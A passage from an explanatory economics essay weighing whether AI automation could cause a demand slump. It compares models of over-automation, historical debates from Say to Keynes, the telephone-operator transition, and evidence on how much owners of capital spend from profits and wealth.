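These results depend on the saved wages not returning to the firms as sales. When AI replaces a worker who was paid 1, the employer pays the AI supplier 0.3 and keeps 0.7, minus integration costs. In the basic model, neither the firms' owners nor the AI supplier's staff and shareholders buy anything from the firms. The model also has no investment and no interest rate that a central bank could cut.

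An extension of the model lets owners spend a fraction h of their profits on the product. Before integration costs, each automated task then reduces the market's sales by ℓ − hs instead of ℓ. With h at 0.2, the fraction that owners spend in Imas's example economy, firms automate 64% of tasks instead of 65%, and the joint optimum stays at 35%. Owners' spending makes so little difference because the last tasks a firm automates save almost nothing after integration costs, which leaves owners with almost no extra profit to spend.

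Without integration costs, owners' spending makes up for the lost demand once h reaches ℓ/s, which is one half in the example. In the prisoner's dilemma case, ℓ is larger than s, so owners couldn't make up for the lost demand even by spending their whole profit.

The extension still treats payments to AI suppliers and integration contractors as lost, though they are income to somebody. For each 1 in wages that workers lose, the market loses 0.35 in sales, while owners, suppliers and contractors together receive 1. If they spent 35% of it on the product, sales wouldn't fall and the gap would close. Owners who spend 20% would fall short, but an AI company's employees would probably spend more.

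The blog post *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, from AI with Mike, criticises the paper for assuming a closed economy with a single sector and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard the single sector as a cautious choice, because layoffs in one real industry reduce sales in all the others. Lost sales do spread this way, but a larger economy also has more places where the owners' and suppliers' money could end up.

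They answer in more detail the objection that the lost income would reappear as spending elsewhere. Rich people could buy more, but they already have most of the mass-market goods they want, and factories can't quickly switch to making luxuries. Owners also save more than workers do, and the extra saving would normally push interest rates down until someone borrowed the money to invest or spend. The authors reply that this fails if rates are already near zero, or if displaced workers have lost their income for good and can't borrow to get by.

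Both replies describe conditions that an economy may or may not meet. Given recent US inflation, a general shortage of spending doesn't look like the current problem. As a possible early sign of strain, the authors cite the first quarter of 2026, when business investment contributed more to US growth than consumer spending did. But you would also expect this if investment were making up for weak consumption, which can't happen in a model without investment. They acknowledge that AI has not displaced workers on the scale their argument needs. They suggest looking for an industry whose profits fall while its firms make mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits.

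Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that competition pushes firms to automate too much if enough of the money doesn't return to them as sales, but they don't show that this must happen.

### A price fall instead of a slump

The model also doesn't represent a recession, because each firm makes the same amount however many workers it replaces, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Suppose customers other than the workers spend the equivalent of 1,000 salaries a year on the seven firms' product. When every firm automates 65% of its tasks, the price falls by about 12%. The people who lose their pay can afford less, so the workers' share of the goods drops from 26% to 16%, and the other customers get the rest.

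Albrecht expected falling prices to limit the slump in the Citrini scenario. In the seven-firm example, falling prices prevent a slump and no goods go unsold. Firms still automate too much, because lower prices don't change how the loss is divided among them. However, the paper's tally of the damage includes owners' profits and workers' incomes in money terms and leaves out what customers gain from paying less.

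In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), Bayraktar, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, modelled an economy with features the seven-firm example lacks. Households save, own capital and risk moving between high-skilled and low-skilled work, and wages and returns adjust until markets clear. In this model, automation could raise or lower consumption, depending on the assumptions.

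In the pessimistic scenario, low-skilled work disappears quickly, workers find it harder to move up, and few people own the gains. AI also makes existing equipment obsolete, which roughly triples the rate of depreciation. Consumption and capital both end up lower than they would have been without automation. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both end up higher. If AI helps workers move up but the other pessimistic assumptions stay the same, consumption is substantially higher at the same level of automation. Bayraktar describes the pessimistic case as a stress test and uses data on AI adoption, investment, ownership and spending to place the US economy near the boundary between the scenarios.

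*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026), a May version of the same work, concluded that firms can automate too much. Bayraktar drops that claim in the July version because proving it would require a comparison with the best outcome the economy could achieve, which the paper doesn't make. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the result from a single market to a whole economy.

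Some critics accept that the trap exists but object to the proposed tax. *Marx Keynes and AI*, an essay in Unpopular Front, treats the paper as a restatement of Karl Marx's argument that competition forces firms to do things that undermine the system they depend on. It calls a tax "milquetoast" and argues that society should decide together how fast to automate and what to build. The essay also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often make huge investments because they fear their rivals will invest first. If AI spending is like that, the race adds to demand for as long as firms keep building, which complicates the paper's argument.

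### Too fast for the workers

Firms might also automate too fast in an economy with no shortage of customers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) considers displaced workers who need time to move to a new occupation and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. Their pay is lowest early in the transition, just when they run out of credit.

A firm that buys a machine weighs the cost today against savings over many years, discounted at roughly the market interest rate. That would be fine if displaced workers could borrow at the same rate and repay from later earnings. But a worker who is behind on rent and can't borrow values a dollar this year far more than the interest rate implies. The firm has no reason to take this into account, so it automates sooner than it should.

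Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4%. Slowing it still brings important gains when the government already provides generous social insurance. They argue that even a government with no wish to redistribute income would want to slow automation on grounds of efficiency.

The two arguments for a tax rest on different assumptions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument requires competition between firms and a loss of demand. Given both, even a planner who cared only about profits would slow automation down. Beraja and Zorzi's problem arises even with a single firm and even if owners spend every dollar that workers lose. If owners' spending and investment fully replaced workers' spending, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument would fail, but Beraja and Zorzi's would stand. Better access to credit would have the opposite effect,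 because it would help displaced workers through the transition, but firms would still ignore the sales that other firms lose because of their layoffs.

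## Whether cheaper goods and new work would restore demand

Many economists expect an economy to make up lost sales by itself, because cheaper goods leave customers with money to spare and firms find new work for the unemployed. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say made an early case for this in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), arguing that people ultimately pay for goods with other goods. A weaver sells cloth to buy bread and shoes, so making the cloth creates a market for other goods of the same value. James Mill concluded in *Commerce Defended* (1808) that a nation can make too much of one product but never too much of everything. Economists call this idea *Say's law*.

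In *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819), the Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi argued that when machines take away workers' wages, they also take away customers. He imagined a king of England, alone on the island, turning a crank to have automata do all the country's work. Thomas Malthus argued in 1820 that if landowners and capitalists save too much, they increase the supply of goods while reducing demand for them, causing a *general glut*, an excess of nearly everything.

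David Ricardo rejected the idea of general gluts, but he came to think machinery could put people out of work. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, a capitalist pays workers £13,000 a year to produce goods worth £15,000, leaving £2,000 in profit. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead. The capitalist ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, takes the usual £2,000, and has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages. Profit is the same, but more than half the workers are redundant. Ricardo thought cheaper goods would help capitalists save more and rehire people, though perhaps not all of them.

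John Maynard Keynes attacked Say's law itself in *The General Theory* (1936). People can save money that nobody else invests, and output then falls, as it did from 100 to 90 in the example economy.

In February 2026 the analyst Gerard MacDonell used Say's law to argue against the Citrini scenario. Much as Albrecht did, he argued that the income from production must go to someone, "who is likely to spend it" (Cingari, 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). This is weaker than Say's claim, and it leaves open how much that person spends and how soon. MacDonell also thinks the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if spending fell short.

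### What falling prices can do

Citrini Research described a loop of job losses and falling demand with no natural brake. Albrecht answers that falling prices are the brake. When AI makes a service cheaper to produce, its price falls, and people buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Citadel Securities adds that if firms don't cut prices, their profit margins widen, and they can invest the extra profit.

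In the economy of 100, suppose AI lets firms make the same goods with a sixth less labour, at no other cost, so wages fall from 60 to 50. Workers still spend 90% of their income and owners 20%. Before AI, the two groups together spent 62 from current income.

| | Prices unchanged | Firms pass on the whole saving | Prices fall as much as wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
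| Owners' profit in money | 50 | 40 | 33.3 |
| What workers' income can buy | 50 | 55.6 | 60 |
| What owners' income can buy | 50 | 44.4 | 40 |
| Consumption out of current income | 55 | 58.9 | 62 |
| **Shortfall** | **7** | **3.1** | **0** |

If firms pass on the whole saving as lower prices, they close more than half the gap. To close all of it, they would have to cut prices by the same percentage as the wage bill fell, which would leave owners with less money than before AI. Competition might push firms that far in some industries, but there's no general reason to expect it.

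The averages also don't show who gains. A 10% price cut helps a nurse who keeps the same salary but does very little for someone with no income. Prices would have to fall 75% for Citrini's product manager to buy as much as before.

Citadel Securities describes how the price of computing could also limit the number of workers AI replaces. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, and if that demand made computing more expensive than people, firms would stop replacing people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in June 2026 that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more than it had three years earlier. But the research group Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed on its *Economic impact of AI* page, that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Both can be true because newer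 models get more out of each chip. Expensive chips may therefore slow the automation of work that only the largest models can do, but hardly protect work that AI can already do well.

### Debts that don't shrink

Lower prices can also make things worse, because most debts are fixed in money. A household that earns $60,000 and pays $18,000 a year on its mortgage has $42,000 left. If prices fall 10% and its pay doesn't change, that $42,000 buys what about $46,700 used to buy. If its pay falls 10% too, it has only $36,000 left after the mortgage, which buys what $40,000 used to buy. A household with the same pay cut but no debt would be as well off as before.

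When prices fall, debts grow in real value, which shifts wealth from borrowers to lenders, who tend to spend less of an extra dollar. Irving Fisher's *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) describes how this can become a cycle in which borrowers in trouble sell what they own, the sales push prices down further, and the real value of the remaining debts rises again. Fisher estimated that by early 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% since 1929 through repayment and default, but that each dollar they still owed had become 75% more valuable, so the real burden was 40% higher.

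*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the Citrini scenario, in which software companies such as Zendesk default on billions in loans because AI lets their clients write their own software. The clients save money, as Albrecht would expect, but the lenders lose money because they had counted on the old prices.

Given recent US inflation, prices in general don't seem likely to fall soon. But a person's pay can fall even while prices rise, and a product manager who becomes a driver still has the same mortgage.

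### When people have enough of something

A price cut raises total spending on a product only if people buy a lot more of it. If the price halves and customers buy twice as much, they spend the same amount. If they buy only 20% more, they spend 40% less, and the producers need to find other customers or employ fewer workers.

People used far more light as it became cheaper. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), estimated that light in the UK cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled, but income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

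People reach *satiation*, the point at which they want no more of something however cheap it becomes, much sooner with food than with many other goods. Farms employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Farm output nearly tripled while farm employment shrank, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. In *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues from this history that AI won't cause lasting unemployment. The firm has invested billions in AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the history is sound.

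When food and light became cheaper, households spent the savings on other things. A falling share of spending on one product therefore doesn't reduce total demand, as long as people find something else they want to buy. For workers, it also matters how much labor the new purchases require. Making cars and running hospitals and restaurants took many workers.

### New tasks for people

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used US industry data to try to measure whether new work keeps up with automation. They estimated that automation reduced demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987 (the *displacement effect*), while new tasks for people raised it by 0.47% a year (the *reinstatement effect*). Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%.

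Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory also explains why new tasks appear. Automation makes labour cheaper, so firms gain less from further automation and more from finding new things for people to do. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people have gained new tasks faster than machines have taken over old ones. That may be right for the century as a whole, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that since the 1980s automation has displaced labour faster than new tasks have created work for it.

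Albrecht gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent more of their time on sales and service. But the number of tellers has since fallen as customers began to bank on their phones. George gives the example of spreadsheets. After their introduction, the US lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

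Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why new jobs could stop replacing lost ones. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do everything people can do. Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again, and argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer (someone who writes instructions for AI systems) decides what output is needed, drafts a request, reads the answer and tries again, and people could do all of that long before AI systems existed. An AI system that could do every basic task would be able to do a new job as soon as somebody invented it.

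### Paying for a person

Some work might stay with people even then, because customers want a person to do it. Imas, who now directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, made this argument in the interview with Patel and calls such work the *relational sector*, which includes more than ballet dancers. A doctor, for example, spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If AI took over all of that and patients would still pay more for a human to explain the diagnosis, the doctor's job would survive.

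Imas and colleagues tested part of this by having people bid real money for an art print. They told some bidders that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people bid much more for the human-made print than for the AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print were much lower, but bids for the AI-made one were about the same as before. Imas's explanation is that a one-of-a-kind print connects the buyer to the artist in a way that a mass-produced one doesn't, while people regard anything made by AI as a commodity from the start.

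If that's right, it is good news for employment, because one artist can't satisfy everyone by selling more copies. But what holds for art prints may not hold for the whole economy. Imas says that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay for human involvement in ordinary services, and that the argument fails if they would pay extra for it in too few jobs.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts that people would spend enough on human services. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict a world of advanced machines. That economist might expect people to buy all the horses, yogurt and tents they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new manufactured things to buy, and they still spend a negligible share on singers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable.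 A patient might prefer a human therapist to today's software, but perhaps not to a system that matched the best therapists in the world and was available at any hour.

Services provided by people also need paying customers. Ricardo recognized this in 1821 and concluded that workers should want the rich to hire servants rather than buy luxury goods. If most income goes to the owners of AI, jobs such as barista and therapist can replace the lost wages only if the owners, or people they pay, buy those services.

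### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Albrecht also argues that people will always be the cheaper choice for something, however good AI gets. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. Care that takes a person one hour would take the AI six minutes, but in that time the AI could do coding that would take a person 10 hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. So the person should provide the care, even though the AI is better at both.

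The example shows which job a person should take, but not whether they could live on the pay. If an hour of the AI's time costs $200, a human carer can charge up to $20 an hour, because the AI does ten times as much work per hour. If the AI's time falls to $20 an hour, the carer can charge no more than $2, even though their comparative advantage is the same. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. For example, people still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car.

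In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Restrepo uses a formal model to work out what happens to pay. In the model, AI can do any kind of work if it uses enough *compute*, or computing power, and the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. If care were a bottleneck, AI would end up doing some of it as well as coding, unlike in the coding and care example. The number of people is fixed, so if only people provided care, coding would grow without limit while care stayed the same. Once AI provides some of the care, the cost of AI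 care sets the price of human care.

A worker then earns the value of the compute that their labour saves. If the whole workforce saves 100 units of compute and the economy has 900 units, wages are 10% of income. When the supply of compute reaches 9,900 units, wages are 1% of income, even though pay hasn't fallen. The labour share approaches zero as the economy grows.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI, because otherwise a group of workers could do better by leaving to produce in the old way. This requires compute and labour to be the only scarce resources, but workers who left would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies for both. The result also only compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, so pay could still rise during the transition and then drop sharply.

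Korinek and Suh show how that drop could happen before AI can do everything. In their model, people and machines are equally good at the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest. Workers earn more than machines only while workers are scarce. If machines can do a fraction I of all tasks, keeping workers scarce takes more than I/(1 − I) machines per worker. That is one machine per worker at 50%, four at 80%, and 99 at 99%, while at 100% no number is enough. With too few machines, displaced workers have to go back to tasks machines can do, and they earn what a machine would earn.

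In one of their simulations, a burst of automation leaves many harder tasks for people, and wages collapse, then recover once investors have built enough machines. If AI can instead do every task within five or twenty years, wages collapse permanently, even though the economy grows much faster than today. Society could prevent this by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

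In both models, someone always buys or invests whatever the economy produces, so neither can have a slump. They can help show whether people could live on their wages, but not whether firms could find customers.

### How long new work takes to arrive

Even if new work eventually makes up for the old, that may take a long time. Robert Allen called the early decades of British industrialisation *Engels' pause*. He estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the US and UK have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s.

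The best-documented example of machines replacing an entire occupation is that of telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half of the US network, usually one city at a time. Because cities switched at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares those that had switched with those that hadn't.

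After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80% almost immediately. The lost jobs were about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. Yet women in this group who came of age later were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became secretaries, at similar pay, or waitresses, at lower pay. The employment estimate is imprecise, however, and a loss as large as the missing operator jobs is near the edge of its margin of error.

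The operators who lost their jobs did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar women in cities that hadn't switched. Operators who had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had found work a year later, 18 of them at the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less.

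Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery came from firms finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. A doctor who had wanted a stenographer, for example, no longer had to compete with the telephone company for one. Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the recovery, since AT&T usually raised its rates when it switched a city to dialling. The new system also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

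This is encouraging, but AI could affect far more people at once. Telephone operators were about 2% of working women, and AT&T took twenty years to replace them. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of all workers, and nobody knows how long that would take. Women who would once have become operators took secretarial and clerical jobs instead, but that is also among the work that AI does best.

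The recovery did not happen in the cities where the early years of the Great Depression were worst. Young women's employment there fell after the switch, and the worse the local downturn, the larger the fall. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers have little reason to invent new jobs when demand is weak. If so, new work will appear most slowly when consumer demand is already weak.

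## Whether owners of capital would spend what workers no longer earn

If employers invent new jobs slowly when demand is weak, consumer demand in the meantime depends largely on how much of the workers' lost income the owners of capital spend. In the economy of 100, owners spend 20 cents of each extra dollar and workers spend 90, so each dollar that moves from wages to profits cuts consumption by 70 cents. If real owners spend much more than 20 cents, automation might have little effect on total spending and mostly change who spends.

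### Who the owners are

The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, usually through a retirement account, but the median holding among them was only about $52,000. At a 2% dividend yield, that holding would pay about $1,000 a year, compared with the $68,000 that the average private-sector employee earns. The Fed estimates that the richest tenth of households own roughly nine tenths of household-owned shares. *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, an analysis by Hoham and Yang for the Dallas Fed, estimates that the top fifth of earners hold 71% of household wealth, up from 61% in the 1990s.

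A typical family's main asset is a house. Patel thinks a house is a poor way to share in the gains from AI, because it does nothing to help produce AI and its value comes largely from being near other people. Traditional pensions don't help much either, because a retired teacher on a fixed pension usually gets the same cheque however well the pension fund's shares do, and any surplus goes to the employer.

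Some of the profit goes to shareholders abroad, who add to US demand only if they buy American goods. Most of the rest would go to a small number of rich households, so their spending habits matter most.

### What owners do with an extra dollar

People with less wealth tend to spend more of any extra income. Fisher and Johnson (2018), in *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, found this pattern in a survey that follows the same American families over many years. Equitable Growth's *Wealth inequality and the marginal propensity to consume* describes a model in which the ratio of a family's wealth to its income has the most influence on how much of an extra dollar it spends. The kind of wealth also matters. Families with a valuable house, a high income and almost nothing in the bank, whom economists call the "wealthy hand-to-mouth", may spend nearly every extra dollar they get. Families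 with a lot of shares they could easily sell, such as the owners of AI companies, spend much less of it.

Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income. The pattern was weaker for an extra dollar than for income as a whole, so the rich would spend somewhat more of a new gain than their average spending rate suggests.

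In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that the richest 1% of Americans have saved far more since the early 1980s than before. Their savings did not lead to more investment. Other households and the government borrowed the money and spent it, so goods kept selling. But in *Indebted Demand* (2021), the same economists argue that the interest these borrowers owe the rich reduces spending later, because it moves money from people who spend most of it to people who don't.

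Owners can receive a company's profit as a dividend, or the company can keep the money, in which case its shares should become more valuable. People treat the two very differently. Baker, Nagel and Wurgler (2006), in *The Effect of Dividends on Consumption*, compared households whose investments had earned the same total return and found that those who received more of it as dividends spent more. They also looked at accounts at a brokerage. For each extra dollar of ordinary dividends, customers withdrew about a dollar more, as long as the dividend was of moderate size. Some investors may think of dividends as income and of price gains as savings, or expect dividends to continue. Selling shares also takes effort and can mean paying tax. (A withdrawal isn't necessarily spent, so the brokerage data probably overstate the effect.)

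Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020), in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, found the same difference in Sweden at every level of wealth. The poorer half of Swedes spent about 23% of the increase in value of shares they kept, and the richest 30% spent about 3%.

Owners would probably spend less if AI companies kept their profits than if they paid them out. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta and could have it pay out much more in dividends, but prefers it to build data centres. Meta still spends that money, but on investment rather than consumption.

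### From wealth to income

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares parts of the US where residents own a lot of shares with parts where they own few. When share prices rose nationally, the areas where residents owned more shares gained more jobs at businesses that serve local customers, but not at firms that sell to the rest of the country. From the size of this effect, the paper estimates that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

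Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in the Federal Reserve note *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, got a lower figure from national data, slightly more than 1 cent a year per dollar of shares. They also estimate that an extra dollar of wealth of any kind raises annual spending by 0.8 cents if it belongs to the top fifth of earners and by 7.5 cents if it belongs to anyone else. They think the growing concentration of wealth explains most of the weakness in consumer spending after the 2008 financial crisis.

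The 3.2 cents is spending per dollar of wealth, so it can't be compared directly with the 20 cents that Imas's owners spend per dollar of income. A dollar of wealth brings in only a few cents of income a year. Suppose AI raises a company's annual profit by $5, and investors value the company at 20 times its profit, so its shares gain $100. Owners who spend 3.2 cents per dollar of wealth would then spend an extra $3.20 a year, or 64% of the extra profit.

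| Whose spending | Extra spending per year | Share of the $5 profit |
|---|---|---|
| American shareholders, local data | $3.20 | 64% |
| Richest 30% of Swedes | $3.00 | 60% |
| American shareholders, national data | $1.00 | 20% |
| Top fifth of American earners, all wealth | $0.80 | 16% |

Imas's 20% is near the bottom of this range. The two lowest figures are probably too low, because Beach and colleagues hold income constant and so leave out whatever owners spend from their dividends. Those figures also come from national data, in which many other things changed at the same time. The 64% may be too high, because it is an average over everyone who owns shares, and the founders and early investors who would receive much of the profit from AI are far richer than the average shareholder. If investors were more optimistic and valued the shares at 30 times profit, the same $5 would add $150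 to the shares' value, and the top figure would rise to 96%.

### How much of the shopping the rich already do

Moody's Analytics estimates that the top tenth of Americans by income did 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The popular claim that they do half the spending comes from the firm's earlier estimate of 49.2%, made before it changed its method to reflect taxes. The government's household survey gives a share less than half as large.

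| Estimate | Top tenth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% (2020s average) |
| Dallas Fed, similar method | n/a | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Government survey combined with national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | n/a |
| Government survey alone | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2020s average) |

Moody's infers each group's spending by estimating its disposable income and subtracting the saving implied by changes in its wealth. Any error in the saving estimate therefore makes the spending estimate wrong too. The economist Antoine Levy points out that, by most estimates, the top tenth receive only 30–37% of income after taxes and benefits. They also save a larger share of it than other people do, so their share of spending should be even lower.

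The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys households about what they buy, but people forget some of their spending, especially on gambling losses, alcohol and media subscriptions, and the richest are the least willing to answer. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, notes that the survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts. To fill the gap, BLS statisticians have combined the two sources in an experimental series, in which the top tenth's share of spending hardly changed, from 26.3% in 2000 to 25.7% in 2023. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimate of 45%, is more confident that the share has risen than he is in that figure.

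If Levy is right about the ceiling and the survey is too low, the real share is probably between 23% and 37%.

The top tenth by income includes many people who live on their pay, such as surgeons, lawyers and couples who both write software, so none of these numbers is the share of spending done by owners of capital. In the Citrini scenario, some of these people lose their jobs. A high figure could therefore mean that the economy is more exposed to office layoffs.

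The New York Fed's *Tracking the K-Shaped Economy* (2026) found that households earning more than $125,000 drove the growth in retail spending since 2023. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reported that the net worth of the top 1% rose by more than 25% after inflation in that time, while the middle 40% of households gained less than 10%. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reported new data suggesting that the spending gap may have started to close, but also economists' warnings that poorer households may be relying on credit.

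Hoham and Yang tested whether concentrated income and wealth make the economy more fragile. They simulated American households as they were in 2022 and again with the less concentrated incomes and wealth of 1998, then simulated the same bad year for both versions. When unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, total consumption fell less in the 2022 version, because more of the spending came from people with income besides wages. When the return on assets dropped from 4% to zero, consumption fell more in the 2022 version. The differences were small in both cases.

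Their shocks resemble mild recessions, though, whereas the S&P 500 falls by 38% in Citrini's scenario. At 3.2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, each $10 trillion that shareholders lost would cut spending by $320 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP. At 1 cent, the cut would be $100 billion. Owners lose wealth while workers lose pay in that scenario, so nobody's spending rises to make up the difference. The result would be quite different in a milder version where AI firms get richer while office workers get poorer.

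### An economy whose owners have enough

Imas explains the worst case with a parable that the economist Tom Cunningham suggested. On an island, 100 workers gather fish and coconuts using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, so the workers all move to the coconut groves, and since fish are cheap they may be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The island could produce 10,000 items a day with its machines, but it sells only the 200 that the owners eat.

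In the economy of 100 with no investment, output equals baseline consumption divided by one minus the average MPC, which weights the MPCs of workers and owners by their shares of income. Before AI, the average MPC is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. Baseline consumption is 38, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

If AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices fall by 30%, people can buy more, but they already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40. The average marginal propensity to consume drops to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Owners' income rises only from 40 to about 50, while workers' income falls from 60 to less than 3.

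The next table keeps baseline consumption at 40 and varies the labour share. The last column shows how much of each extra dollar owners would have to spend to keep output at 100.

| Labour share | Output if owners spend 20% | What owners must spend to keep output at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 15% |
| 50% | 89 | 30% |
| 30% | 68 | 47% |
| 5% | 52 | 58% |

So even if workers earned almost nothing, output would not fall if owners spent at least 58 cents of each extra dollar. The estimates in the earlier table range from 16 to 64 cents. Output would be about 50 at the lowest estimate and about 115 at the highest, if the economy could produce that much. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether owners would replace workers as customers.

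The outcome for workers is much the same whether or not owners of capital spend what workers no longer earn. If output stays at 100 and the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, workers earn 5 instead of 60.

In the no-investment version, output consists entirely of consumption, so the 40 that people leave unspent, nearly all of it owners' money, must equal the 40 of baseline consumption that households pay for out of savings or on credit. In effect, owners lend everyone else the money to keep shopping every year, much as Mian, Straub and Sufi say the rich have done since the 1980s. People without wages couldn't borrow like that for long, and output would fall below 52 when their credit ran out.

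### Why Imas doubts it would happen

Imas doesn't expect output to shrink, partly because the labour share would have to collapse first, and even people who expect AI to advance very quickly usually assume a gradual transition. But the example doesn't support the claim about a collapse very well. With baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share falls below 57%. The labour share would have to fall a long way only if cheaper goods raised baseline consumption much more. If it rose to 60, for example, output would hold until the labour share reached about 29%.

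The other reasons to doubt that output would shrink are better. Past generations couldn't have imagined wanting air conditioning or video games, and AI might give rich people new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life. Owners' savings could also pay for investment, and when Imas adds investment to the model, a slump follows only if interest rates can't fall far enough. Governments would also probably step in before output shrank. Imas concludes that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but that the conditions for a contraction are unlikely to all hold at once.

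According to Imas, Trammell called the essay "pretty dumb" because its conditions were so implausible. Imas answered that this was the point of writing it. Patel finds the lack of investment hardest to believe, since AI that could do any job would make data centres and chip factories extremely valuable.

The story of the Mongolian economist, who couldn't foresee new products, is another reason to doubt that demand becomes satiated. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* applies the same reasoning to people's long-run wellbeing.

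But new products can't settle the question alone, because rich people have other reasons not to spend. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes found that saving for emergencies and for heirs fits the evidence best, and some people want wealth for its own sake. The top 1% saved more after the 1980s, when there were plenty of new products to buy. The fall to 52 also happens even if owners always want more. They spend 20 cents of each extra dollar however rich they get, and the slump happens because nobody invests the other 80.

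An article published by the IMF (2016) argues that if robots lowered wages, the owners of capital would buy the extra output. It assumes they would invest at first, buying enough machines to more than make up for any temporary fall in consumption. Later, as their share of income grew, they would consume more. If that is right, workers could lose most of their income without any shortage of demand.

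### Owners who save too little

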